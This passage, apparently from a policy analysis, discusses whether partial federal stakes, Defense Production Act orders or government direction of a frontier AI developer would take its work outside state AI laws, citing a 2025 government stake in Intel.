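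Partial federal ownership would move much less development outside the state laws. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, which remained a private company. A similar stake in a frontier developer would leave its state duties in place. So would an order under the Defense Production Act to serve military customers first, since a company can generally fill such an order and still publish its reports. The difficult case would be a developer that kept its private shareholders while federal officials chose its managers, directed its research and decided who could use its models. A court would have to decide whether the company and the government were still really separate, and a single ruling could change the share of development outside the state laws by more than all the defense contracts signed so far.
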